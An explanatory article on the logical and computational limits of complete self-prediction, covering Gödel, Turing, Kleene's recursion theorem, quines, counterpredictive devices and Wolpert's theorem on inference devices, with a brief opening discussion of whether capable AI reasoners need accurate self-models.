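# Logical and computational limits on complete self-prediction

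## What would complete self-prediction require?

Complete self-prediction is a reasoner's ability to state every one of its outputs correctly before producing it. A reasoner is anything that takes in questions or observations and produces answers or actions, such as a person, a computer program or an idealised machine on paper. Theorems of mathematical logic and computer science, the oldest from the 1930s, limit this ability for reasoners that work by fixed rules. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in any contradiction-free system of mechanical rules that allows elementary arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that no mechanical procedure can answer every question of certain simple kinds about what machines will do.

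These results bear on a dispute about self-models. A self-model is whatever a reasoner stores or computes that represents its own program, state or behaviour, such as a robot's record of how far its arm reaches or a full copy of the reasoner's own code. Some researchers hold that highly capable reasoning needs an accurate self-model. Others reply that the theorems rule out a perfect self-model, so a strong reasoner must rely on a partial, approximate one and cannot need a perfect one. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because the theorems are about programs and proofs, not about how accurate a self-model has to be.

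### Why a reasoner might need a model of itself

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast someone playing a video game with an agent that lives inside the world it is trying to change. The player can hold the whole game in mind and doesn't have to think about themselves. The embedded agent is smaller than its world and is made of the same kind of parts, so it has to reason about itself as one more physical system, which it might improve or damage. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of its environment. This doesn't rule out storing an exact copy of its own program, for which it may have plenty of room.

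Another reason for an agent to predict itself is that other agents may be predicting it, so predicting them requires working out what they expect it to do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a mathematical framework on this idea, in which agents forecast their own actions along with everything they will observe. They call this self-prediction, but their agents compute probabilities for possible actions, which is less demanding than stating the next action outright.

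There are also more everyday arguments. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a robot butler, which must understand its own capabilities to judge which tasks it can do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) expects the most capable AI systems to get better at identifying knowledge about themselves and using it when they act, a skill called situational awareness.

All of this is plausible, but it consists of examples and expectations, not proof. The closest result is in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which shows that any agent able to generalise over a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, but that model need not include the agent. *Scheming AIs*, however, allows that advanced systems might do a good deal without situational awareness, especially if their developers try to prevent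 it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes deliberately building such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and give probabilities for answers without any situational awareness. If that design worked, limits on self-models would hinder it very little.

### Three tasks

"Knowing oneself completely" can mean at least three things, and the theorems have very different consequences for each. A small program called Quiz helps distinguish them. Quiz takes a yes-or-no question as text, sometimes a question about Quiz itself, and prints yes or no. For example, when asked whether 91 is prime, it prints no, since 91 is 7 times 13.

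A reasoner has self-description if it has its own complete program text. With the text in memory, Quiz can answer "Is your program more than ten thousand characters long?" by counting the characters. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows how to write a program that obtains and uses its own full text without having to contain an endless series of descriptions of descriptions.

Self-prediction means stating one's own later output correctly before producing it. Quiz can sometimes do this. When asked "Will you print no when someone asks you whether 91 is prime?", it can run through the calculation, see that the result is no, and print yes. The text alone doesn't show that result, so Quiz has to work it out, which takes about as long as answering the original question. But Quiz cannot correctly answer "Will you print no in reply to this question?" If it prints no, the right answer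 was yes, and if it prints yes, the right answer was no. Printing nothing avoids the error but leaves the question unanswered. Quiz fails here even if it has every character of its program in memory, so the cause cannot be a gap in its self-description.

Self-verification means proving that one's own method of reasoning never yields a falsehood or a contradiction. Quiz could answer yes to "Is every answer you print true?", but so could an unreliable program, so a proof is needed. The proof must cover every answer Quiz could give, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Predicting outputs does not help much with this, because a program that printed yes to everything would be perfectly predictable and often wrong.

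### Programs as text

Proofs about these tasks require an exact definition of a program, which Turing supplied. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The program is the finite list of rules that specify this for each combination of state and symbol. One of Turing's examples uses four states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end.

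Turing then turned such lists into strings of letters. The first rule of that machine (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA in his code. Replacing the letters with digits turns the machine's four rules, with a separator after each, into the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. So one can write a machine's program on a tape, and a second machine can copy it, compare it or search it like any other text.

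Turing's universal machine relies on this. Its tape starts with the description of another machine. The universal machine finds the rule that applies to the other machine's current condition, writes out the condition that comes next, and repeats. One fixed machine can therefore compute anything that any Turing machine can. A laptop running downloaded software relies on the same principle. For the same reason, Quiz can take its own text as the subject of a question as easily as the text of any other program.

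Unlike a laptop, a Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some functions that are computable in this sense might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, so a computable function may be impossible to compute in practice. It also notes that if a machine with endless time and tape can't do a task, no computer anyone could build can do it either.

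A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some Turing machine, given any question in the family, stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. Otherwise the family is undecidable. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives this definition and also distinguishes a weaker property. A family is only semidecidable if a procedure stops with yes whenever yes is the right answer but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program ever stops, is undecidable by a variant of Turing's argument. It is semidecidable because one can run the program and report yes if it stops, but a program's failure to stop within a year, for example, does not show that it never will.

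A single question can never be undecidable in this sense, because some algorithm outputs the correct answer to it, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is (Poonen 2012, *Undecidable problems*). For a yes-or-no question, either a program that only prints yes or a program that only prints no is correct. Poonen distinguishes this from a second sense, in which a single statement is "undecidable" because a particular set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it.

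### Proofs and the box

A formal system consists of a set of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can check whether a sequence is a proof, because recognizing axioms and applying rules are both mechanical. The standard example for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

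A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. Suppose it proves both φ and not-φ. From φ it can derive "φ or ψ", where ψ is any statement, and from "φ or ψ" and not-φ it can derive ψ.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. For example, a system whose only axiom is "91 is prime", with no rules of inference, is consistent because it proves nothing that contradicts the axiom, but it is not sound because 91 = 7 × 13.

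Proofs, like programs, can be written as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for "the system in question has a proof of φ". φ and □φ are different claims, since φ might be about prime numbers, while □φ is about whether a certain kind of sequence exists. Consistency is written ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", where ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statements of the form □φ → φ, "if the system proves φ, then φ", together express soundness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, but that, by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only for the φ it already proves.

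This makes Quiz's third task precise. Suppose Quiz goes through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one, printing yes when it reaches a proof of the statement in question and no when it reaches a proof of the statement's negation. For some statements it finds neither, and the search never ends. Quiz's answers are as trustworthy as Peano arithmetic, so to verify itself Quiz would need Peano arithmetic to prove its own soundness, or at least its own consistency.

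### The diagonal pattern

Many of the impossibility proofs use the same trick. For example, four programs that print yes or no could each receive the text of all four as input, one text at a time. The answers might look like this, with bold type marking where a program receives its own text.

| | Text of 1 | Text of 2 | Text of 3 | Text of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
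| Program 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Program 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Flipped diagonal | no | no | yes | yes |

The diagonal reads yes, yes, no, no, and the last row reverses each entry. The last row differs from program 1's row in the first column, from program 2's in the second, and so on, so it cannot belong to any of the four programs. The difference can be as small as one entry, since the last row matches program 4's row everywhere except in the fourth column.

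With four programs this isn't a problem, since anyone can write a fifth. It becomes a problem when a list is supposed to contain every program of some kind. If a program of that kind could produce the flipped row, it would be on the list, say at number 1,000, and in column 1,000 it would have to print the opposite of what it prints. So either the list is incomplete or no program of that kind produces the flipped row. Turing points out that a hasty version of the argument overlooks the second possibility. It assumes that a machine could compute the flipped sequence, and so seems to show that the computable sequences of digits cannot be numbered in a list at all.

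*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "diagonalization" to an argument Georg Cantor published in 1891. Gödel and Turing later used related methods. The paper applies the flip to laboratory equipment. A predictor forecasts which of two results an experiment will record. The controller receives the forecast during the same run and sets the apparatus to record the other result. Quiz's awkward question has the same structure, except that one program is both predictor and controller.

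### "Not always" and "not ever"

The flip shows that for each reasoner, there is at least one question about its own behaviour that it does not answer correctly. This is what "no reasoner can always predict itself" means. The stronger claim that "no reasoner can ever predict itself" would mean that every reasoner fails on all such questions, and Quiz's correct forecast about 91 refutes it.

A third claim, between these two, is that some single question defeats every reasoner. "Will you print no in reply to this question?" is not an example. Any program that receives it gets stuck, but "you" refers to a different program each time. If a second program is asked whether Quiz will print no in reply to that question, no contradiction arises. The proof-searching version of Quiz illustrates this. If Peano arithmetic is sound, that version can print neither yes nor no, so it searches forever. Anyone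 who accepts the soundness of Peano arithmetic can therefore conclude that it never prints no. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) makes the general point about AI systems that limits of this sort concern guarantees over all inputs, or within a specified proof system, and do not make every individual case unsolvable.

In the dispute about self-models, a proof that a self-model fails somewhere is not enough to show that it must be wrong about ordinary matters, or wrong by some minimum amount. A self-model that went wrong only on questions built to defeat it might still serve all its owner's purposes. Computation time is a separate obstacle. A reasoner may be able to work out what it will do tomorrow but not finish the calculation until the day after, even when the question involves no paradox.

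## Can a program contain a complete description of itself?

A program can contain a complete description of itself, and such a program may be very short. Kleene's recursion theorem settled the question in 1938. Many people are still suspicious of the idea, because a complete copy of a thing inside itself would seem to need another copy inside it, and so on forever. This regress prevents a finite program from containing its entire text as a smaller part of that text, but it doesn't rule out self-description.

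### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, gives this one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program doesn't look up its own file on the disk. Its first line gives the name s to a piece of text. Between the quotation marks, \n stands for a line break, so s is itself two lines long:

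```
s = %r
print(s %% s)
```

This text is a template with two special marks. Python replaces %r with the text the program supplies, adding quotation marks around it and writing any line break as \n. It replaces %% with a single percent sign.

In the program's second line, "s % s" uses s as both the template and the text to insert into it. Python replaces the %r in "s = %r" with a quoted copy of s, which produces the program's first line. It then changes the %% in "print(s %% s)" to %, which produces the second line, so the output matches the program character for character.

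A lecture at UMass Amherst puts the same idea into an English instruction, slightly reworded here: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks.

Printing is only one thing a program can do with its text. A small change makes the quine measure itself:

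```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The program rebuilds its full text, uses "len" to count the characters, and prints 50, its own length including the line break. Quiz could count its own characters in the same way.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene's theorem extends this from printing and counting to every task a program can carry out. Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina state it for Turing machines. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, a program text and some further input w. Then there is a program R that, given only w, does exactly what A would do given R's text and w. So a programmer can write A as if it will receive the right text, and the theorem guarantees a program that does the same task without being given that text.

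The proof uses one tool, a procedure that builds an input into a program. Given a program p and an input d, the procedure produces fix(p, d), the text of a program that, given w, runs p on the inputs d and w. This is mechanical, since the procedure only has to store d alongside p. The proof then has two steps.

1. Write a program D that takes a text t and an input w, works out fix(t, t), and runs A on fix(t, t) and w.
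2. Let R be fix(D, D), which is D with its own text built in.

When R receives w, it runs D on D's text and w. D works out fix(D, D), which is R's text, and hands it to A:

R(w) = D(D, w) = A(fix(D, D), w) = A(R, w).

D has the same role here as the template s in the quine, and fix(D, D) corresponds to "s % s". In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in only two lines at the end of a section. Moschovakis discusses eighteen results that depend on it, including the existence of a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves its own description there.

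The theorem does not imply that every program has access to its own text. Quiz, as first written, may store nothing about itself, but there is another program that does Quiz's job and also has its own text available. With the construction above, R is only about twice as long as A, plus a fixed amount for the machinery. R also inherits A's faults, so if A would run forever on R's text and w, then R runs forever on w. Whoever built R can prove that the text R uses is R's own, but whether a machine can itself know which program it is needs a separate argument.

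### The map inside the map

The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave a well-known version of the regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Royce imagines smoothing a patch of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it, exact down to the smallest marking. The map is now one of the markings in England, so it must include a picture of itself. That picture must include a smaller picture, and the series can never end, because a map with no map inside it would make the original imperfect.

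Royce connected the idea with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, rather than concluding that it was absurd. Under this definition, a collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because each number n can be paired with the even number 2n. No finite collection can be paired with only a part of itself, so a program of 40 characters cannot contain a copy of all 40 and still have characters left over.

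The first quine above is 40 characters long and contains no complete copy of itself. It contains s, which is 20 characters long, and an instruction for turning s into the whole text. The full 40-character copy appears only when the program runs, in its working memory and output. A map on the ground does not run and represents each place by a corresponding spot, so it can represent itself only by including another map. The regress rules out self-description by one-to-one picture, but a program can describe itself without such a picture.

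John von Neumann faced the same regress when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes his first design. The machine floats on an endless lake among drifting switches, girders, cutting tools and other parts. It carries a tape made of girders in a zigzag, where a girder sticking out means 1 and a gap means 0. The tape lists the machine's parts and how they connect, but not the tape's own contents.

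The machine first treats the tape as instructions, gathering and assembling parts to build a second machine without a tape. Then it treats the tape as data, copying the ones and zeros onto a new tape without interpreting them, and attaches the new tape to complete the second machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, credits this double use of the tape with avoiding an infinite regress of descriptions. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, shows that a machine that can already build anything from a description needs only a description of itself and the ability to copy that description to reproduce itself.

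### Program and state

While a program runs, its text stays the same but its state changes. The state is everything in the machine's memory at a given moment, including half-finished calculations and the machine's current point in the program. A simple counting argument limits a reasoner's ability to keep an exact record of its own state.

A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and a part of it with m bits has only 2ᵐ. If m is smaller than n, at least two states of the whole machine leave the part in the same state, so the part's state cannot show which one the machine is in. For example, a 10-bit machine has 1,024 states and a 9-bit part of it has 512, so each state of the part corresponds, on average, to two states of the machine.

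This limit doesn't apply to a quine because a quine only has to reproduce one fixed text, which its author knew in advance, whereas a record of the machine's state would have to be correct for whichever of the 2ⁿ states the machine is in. The limit also doesn't apply to machines that never use most of their states. For example, if the second half of a machine's memory always duplicates the first half, the first half is a complete record of the whole.

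Physics has a similar result. Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or randomly. The result covers only present states, so a machine that can add memory may still be able to store a complete record of the state it was in an hour ago.

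### A computer that simulates its own universe

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) takes the recursion theorem well beyond printing a text, using it to examine whether a computer could work out the future state of the whole universe, including the computer itself. The work appeared in a journal as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), and Wolpert revised the preprint in March 2026.

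Wolpert's universes consist of a computer and its surroundings. Time passes in discrete steps and nothing happens by chance. The surroundings have a finite number of possible states, while the computer can keep adding memory without limit. His two most important assumptions are that a Turing machine can calculate how the universe develops and that the computer inside the universe can run any Turing machine. Under these assumptions, for any chosen moment, there is a program that makes the computer eventually stop with its memory containing a full description of the universe at that moment.

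The proof has the same form as the measuring quine. Let A be a program that takes a program text and a description of the surroundings, and calculates what the universe would look like at the chosen moment if the computer in it had started with that program. The first assumption guarantees that A exists and always finishes. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that acts like A with R's own text as the program text, and the second assumption guarantees that the computer can run R. So R calculates the state of the universe it is running in. The chosen moment is part of A, so a different moment generally requires a different program.

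In Wolpert's example, someone loads such a program onto a laptop with expandable memory, enters the state of everything outside the laptop, isolates the laptop from its surroundings and starts the program. When the program stops, its output describes the laptop and the rest of the world at a chosen moment, including the person who started it.

Wolpert's proof shows that self-simulation is mathematically possible. He does not assume that the actual universe meets the proof's conditions, and he leaves open whether quantum physics would prevent self-simulation, since the no-cloning theorem forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state.

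Provided the surroundings have more than one possible state, the computer always finishes after the moment it is simulating. If it finished by then, its memory at that moment would already hold the final output, which describes both the surroundings and that same memory. The memory would have to contain all of itself plus something more, which is impossible for a finite string. The objection to Royce's map succeeds this time, because the description and what it describes have to exist at the same moment. Once the moment has passed, the computer can use additional memory to hold a complete description of its earlier, smaller contents.

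The self-simulating laptop therefore finishes its perfect description of a moment only after that moment has passed. Wolpert leaves open how long the delay must be, including the smallest possible ratio of finishing time to simulated time. The delay applies only to a complete description. For example, a program that waits a million steps and then prints "yes" could easily report that output at the start. How far such shortcuts can go is a question about computation time.

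### Running oneself step by step

The most obvious way for a program to predict itself from its own text is to run that text. Suppose it does so one step at a time, as Turing's universal machine follows the rules of another machine, and each simulated step takes, say, ten real steps. After 1,000 steps, the program has simulated its own first 100. By step 100 it had simulated its first 10, and by step 10 only its first. The simulations sit inside one another like Royce's maps, but at any moment there are only finitely many, because each has run for fewer steps than the one around it.

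The program therefore never simulates a step before executing it. It doesn't finish simulating step 1,000 until it reaches step 10,000, so the simulation is by then 9,000 steps behind. A more efficient simulator would shrink the gap, but even with one step of work per simulated step, it could at best keep pace. A second, faster computer could overtake the first, but that would be one machine predicting another. To predict itself, a program needs a way to compute the result without simulating every step.

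Now suppose a program simulates itself until the simulated version prints yes or no, and then prints the same answer. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Its task isn't paradoxical, because either answer would make the prediction correct, but the program never prints anything. To print an answer at step 500, it would first have to simulate itself through step 500, which takes more than 500 steps. The same argument rules out every other step.

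A person can prove that in two sentences without running the program, and a different program could find the proof too. Analysing a program's text can answer some questions that running it cannot, but by Rice's theorem no method of analysis can answer any given non-trivial question about what a program computes correctly for every program. The program that waits for its own answer has its complete text in memory, but that text does not include the answer.

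## Why does a prediction fail when the predicted system can act against it?

A prediction can fail because announcing it to the system changes what the system does, and some systems respond to every possible announcement by making it false. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash next, it flashes the other one. Ismael calls such a machine a counterpredictive device. It doesn't need intelligence or free will, and a two-line computer program could do the same.

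Anyone who has seen the wiring knows that the box will flash green if the prediction entered is "red", and red if it is "green". But anyone who has to enter their own prediction into the box will get it wrong. More data doesn't help, because the predictor already knows everything relevant about the box. More time and computing power don't help either, because every calculation has to end with the predictor entering "red" or "green", and both are wrong. The predictor can truthfully say "it will flash the colour I don't name", but that doesn't specify which light will come on.

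This seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and said that nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence. If this intelligence had to feed its predictions into Ismael's box, it would apparently have to be both right and wrong about the light.

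There is no contradiction, because determinism implies only that some prediction will go in and some light will then come on, not that the two will match. Ismael points out that either the prediction will be wrong or the box will malfunction. She compares the case with the philosopher John Earman's story about a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on only if a sensor has detected the probe returning. The rocket therefore fires if and only if it doesn't, so the story can be consistent only if some part of the equipment fails. An infallible predictor would have the same effect as the probe without time travel, because it would bring information about the future to a device that uses it to change that future.

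### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper raised the problem in 1950 in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper's predictor is a physical machine inside the world it predicts. Once another system has information about the predictor, that system's behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself to predict the other system. Popper used Gödel's theorem to argue that it can't always predict itself.

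Popper concluded that even the physics of Newton's time is indeterministic. According to Takács, most later authors draw the weaker conclusion that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability. The box supports the weaker conclusion, because it follows fixed rules and still falsifies every prediction someone feeds into it. A failed prediction made from inside the world is therefore not evidence that the future is undetermined.

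Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) is about people who aren't trying to defy predictions. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of someone's brain and calculates from it that the person will choose tea. The description is of the brain before the person believes this prediction. If the person came to believe it, their brain would change and the description would be out of date. MacKay concluded that the scientist could be right to accept the prediction even though the person would not be bound to accept it. The prediction may still come true after the description is out of date, since someone who likes tea may choose it even after hearing the prediction.

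In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven described a person who deliberately acts against predictions of their behavior. In Takács's example, a diner hears a friend predict that they will order paella, and orders something else. Scriven also considered a predictor who keeps the prediction secret. In Ismael's account of this version, the person has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation, and then acts against the result. If this always worked, keeping the prediction secret would not prevent it from failing.

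David Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both parties could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including how the avoider simulates the predictor, and the avoider has to reproduce that whole calculation. Against any given opponent, either could finish if it had enough time, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. For example, if each needs to calculate for at least a second longer than the other, they can't both have enough time.

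This reply works against Scriven's secret version, which depends on calculation speed. It doesn't affect Ismael's box, which has no calculation to reproduce because it just reads the prediction and lights the other bulb.

### When the prediction is one of the causes

Ismael gives two reasons why an all-knowing predictor fails. The first is a limit on what a predictor inside the world can know. However long its list of facts about the past, Newton's laws allow a world in which every fact on the list is true but an unlisted object arrives in time to change the outcome. To rule this out, the predictor would have to add that nothing else exists, and it could collect facts forever without being entitled to add that.

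According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so at noon a predictor can only have information about events whose light has had time to reach it. What happens in the same place one second later can also depend on things that were up to 300,000 kilometres away at noon, which the predictor could not yet have detected. Even if the total state of the world determines the future, no part of the world ever has information about that total state.

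Ismael's other reason is that the prediction is one of the causes of the event. To calculate which light will come on, the predictor needs the box's input, which is the prediction it is still trying to make. If it assumes the input will be "green", it calculates that the box will flash red. It then has to change its prediction to "red", which means that the box will flash green, and so on.

Ismael compares this with asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no", which is essentially the question Quiz could not answer correctly. Quiz's answer makes itself false immediately, through its meaning, while the prediction in the box example does so after a delay, through a chain of physical causes.

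Only the second reason is needed to explain why predictions about the box fail. Even a predictor with a complete list of everything in the universe would have to enter a colour and would be wrong. The predictor's lack of the total state explains why determinism doesn't guarantee an infallible predictor, even for systems that don't react to predictions.

The second reason matters more for some predictions than for others. Ismael notes that forecasts have almost no effect on the tides in New Zealand. They have a large effect on elections, because published polls influence who votes, and on stock markets, where traders act on one another's predictions. Most voters and traders are not trying to make a forecast false, so forecasts of elections and markets can be useful even though they alter what they describe.

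### Is it only a badly posed task?

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the puzzle shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction while also acting to falsify it, and that it reveals nothing about determinism. He uses a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot the block props up the last domino, and in the farther slot it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the nearer slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the farther one.

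The predictor knows everything about this small world and still cannot succeed. Syrakos takes this as evidence that missing information, which Ismael emphasizes, has nothing to do with the puzzle. He also restates the task without mentioning prediction, as bringing about either a propped-up domino that falls or an unsupported domino that stands after its neighbour hits it. The laws of this world allow neither, so the task is impossible in the same way as drawing a square circle.

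Syrakos also gives an algebraic version. The equation x − 1 = 0 has the solution x = 1. Suppose that people have to announce their solution by adding it to the right-hand side. If p is the announced value, the equation becomes x − 1 = p, so x = p + 1. The original equation was easy to solve, but announcing a solution changes the equation, so the true value is always 1 larger than the announced one.

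He then puts the predictor inside the system. A computer with a mechanical arm sits in a sealed room with the dominoes, and it has data on every molecule in the room, including its own. It simulates the room moment by moment until it reaches the moment when its arm will move the block. At that point it needs the result of the simulation, which it doesn't have yet. If it guesses that the domino will fall, the simulated arm props the domino up, and if it guesses that the domino will stand, the arm leaves it unsupported and it falls. The guesses alternate forever, and a better program wouldn't help because no correct guess exists.

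Syrakos's argument refutes the claim that the box shows determinism leaves the future open. The task remains impossible for any computer, as Syrakos himself insists. He attributes the failure to the rule that gives the block its meaning, which an observer added from outside. But some reasoners consult their own forecasts when they decide what to do, so the connection between forecast and action is part of their program. If such a reasoner always does the opposite of what it forecasts, it cannot have a correct forecast of its action available while it is deciding.

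A reasoner that reads its forecasts and carries on as planned doesn't falsify them. Ismael even describes a decision as a prediction that makes itself true. The box therefore shows only that a reasoner can be built so that its announced forecasts always fail.

Syrakos also argues that a computer cannot predict its own complete state, even if it does not act against the prediction. Suppose that after t seconds, its memory always represents its complete state at 2t seconds. At 5 seconds, the memory represents the state at 10 seconds, which includes a representation of the state at 20 seconds, which includes a representation of the state at 40 seconds, and so on forever. Syrakos concludes that a finite memory would have to hold an infinite amount of information.

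That conclusion doesn't follow for an isolated deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine has only finitely many states, so it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats the same sequence forever, and a finite description can cover its whole future. Syrakos has a better argument based on space, which resembles the counting argument about a machine's record of its present state. If every bit matters, a complete prediction fills the whole memory and leaves no room for any other task. But a prediction of which light will come on takes up only one bit.

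### Wolpert's theorem

A machine can defeat a predictor by reacting to it. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II*, Wolpert proved that no physical computer is predictable to itself, even without a second machine to react to it. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version, which treats a predictor as two facts about each possible history of the universe: how someone set the device up, including the question they put to it, and whether it answers yes or no. He calls anything with these two features an inference device.

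The table below adapts his smallest example to a device that predicts the weather in a universe with only three possible histories.

| History | Setup | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | clear |
| B | 2 | no | clear |
| C | 1 | no | cloudy |

A user who wants to know whether the sky will be clear chooses setup 1, which allows only histories A and C. The answer is correct in both. A user who wants to know whether it will be cloudy chooses setup 2, which allows only history B, where "no" is correct. The device predicts the sky in Wolpert's sense because each question about the sky has a setup that guarantees a correct answer.

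For the device to predict itself, there must also be a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer yes?" and one that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" Any setup works for the first question, because either answer would be correct. The second question has no such setup, because the device answers yes in history A and no in histories B and C, and both answers are wrong.

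For the general proof, let u be a possible history, X(u) the setup in that history, and Y(u) the device's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device predicts a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X(u) = x, Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

Now let Γ be the device's own answer Y, and let γ be −1. In every history u with the required setup, Y(u) would have to equal −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either 1 or −1. Every setup occurs in at least one history, so the required setup does not exist.

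This is the flipped diagonal again, reduced to a single entry. The proof makes no assumptions about speed, memory or the laws of physics. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, points out that the proof applies to devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It applies even if the device gives its answer after the event, or if someone has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand.

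Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* gives a computer credit for a correct answer even if it has false information about the world or has confused the question with another one. Defining prediction leniently in these ways makes the theorem stronger, because a device that fails this test would also fail a more realistic one.

The definition is strict in requiring the device to give a guaranteed correct answer to every question about the quantity, in every history that the setup allows. A device that can answer a thousand questions about itself but fails on one counts as unable to predict itself. The question it fails on is a special case, since it is about the same answer the device is giving. The proof does not rule out a device correctly predicting something it will do the next day.

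Wolpert also shows how to make the question look like one about the outside world. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at 11 o'clock. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe in which the display shows "yes" at 11 leads to a particular state at noon. Let H be the set of those noon states. The computer must answer whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, so the computer is wrong either way.

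Wolpert concludes that Laplace was mistaken, though only in a limited sense. Few people would want to know whether the universe will be outside H, and the theorem doesn't rule out accurate predictions of eclipses or the weather. Every device has some quantity it can't predict, but Wolpert also shows that for any given quantity, some device could predict it.

The theorem also applies to a team of devices. Wolpert considers adding a second device for the questions the first can't answer correctly, a third for those the second can't, and an overseer to choose between them. The whole team is itself a device, so the same proof gives a question it can't answer correctly.

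### The hidden prediction

These arguments do not rule out a second party predicting the first. Wolpert proves that two computers cannot each be guaranteed to predict the other if they can be set up independently, because one might have to match the other's answer while the other has to give the opposite answer. But he also constructs a pair in which one computer correctly predicts the other, though not vice versa.

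The box works the same way. Suppose one person is about to feed it the prediction "green". An onlooker who knows this writes "red" on paper and seals it in an envelope. The box flashes red, so the first person is wrong and the onlooker is right. The onlooker could be right without knowing more about the box than the first person did, because the box never received the onlooker's prediction.

Takács describes an analysis by Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) in which the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same physical world as the system, the system learns of the prediction, and the system acts against it. Sealing the prediction in an envelope until after the event removes the second condition. Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the predicted system are the same, where she argues that prediction is impossible even in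 principle.

That claim does not hold for every self-prediction, since Quiz correctly predicted its own answer about 91. A reasoner may even be able to store a forecast in a part of its memory that its decision process never reads, so that its later action cannot be a reaction to the forecast. The forecast could still be wrong for other reasons, such as a calculation error or a lack of time to finish the calculation.

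Whether anyone could write such predictions about people is a separate question. Aaronson (2013) writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that scientists do not yet know how well an outside observer could predict a human brain without destroying it. The prediction might depend on details that quantum physics prevents the observer from copying, or those details might not matter. Aaronson also notes that a system can be unpredictable to one observer and perfectly predictable to another.

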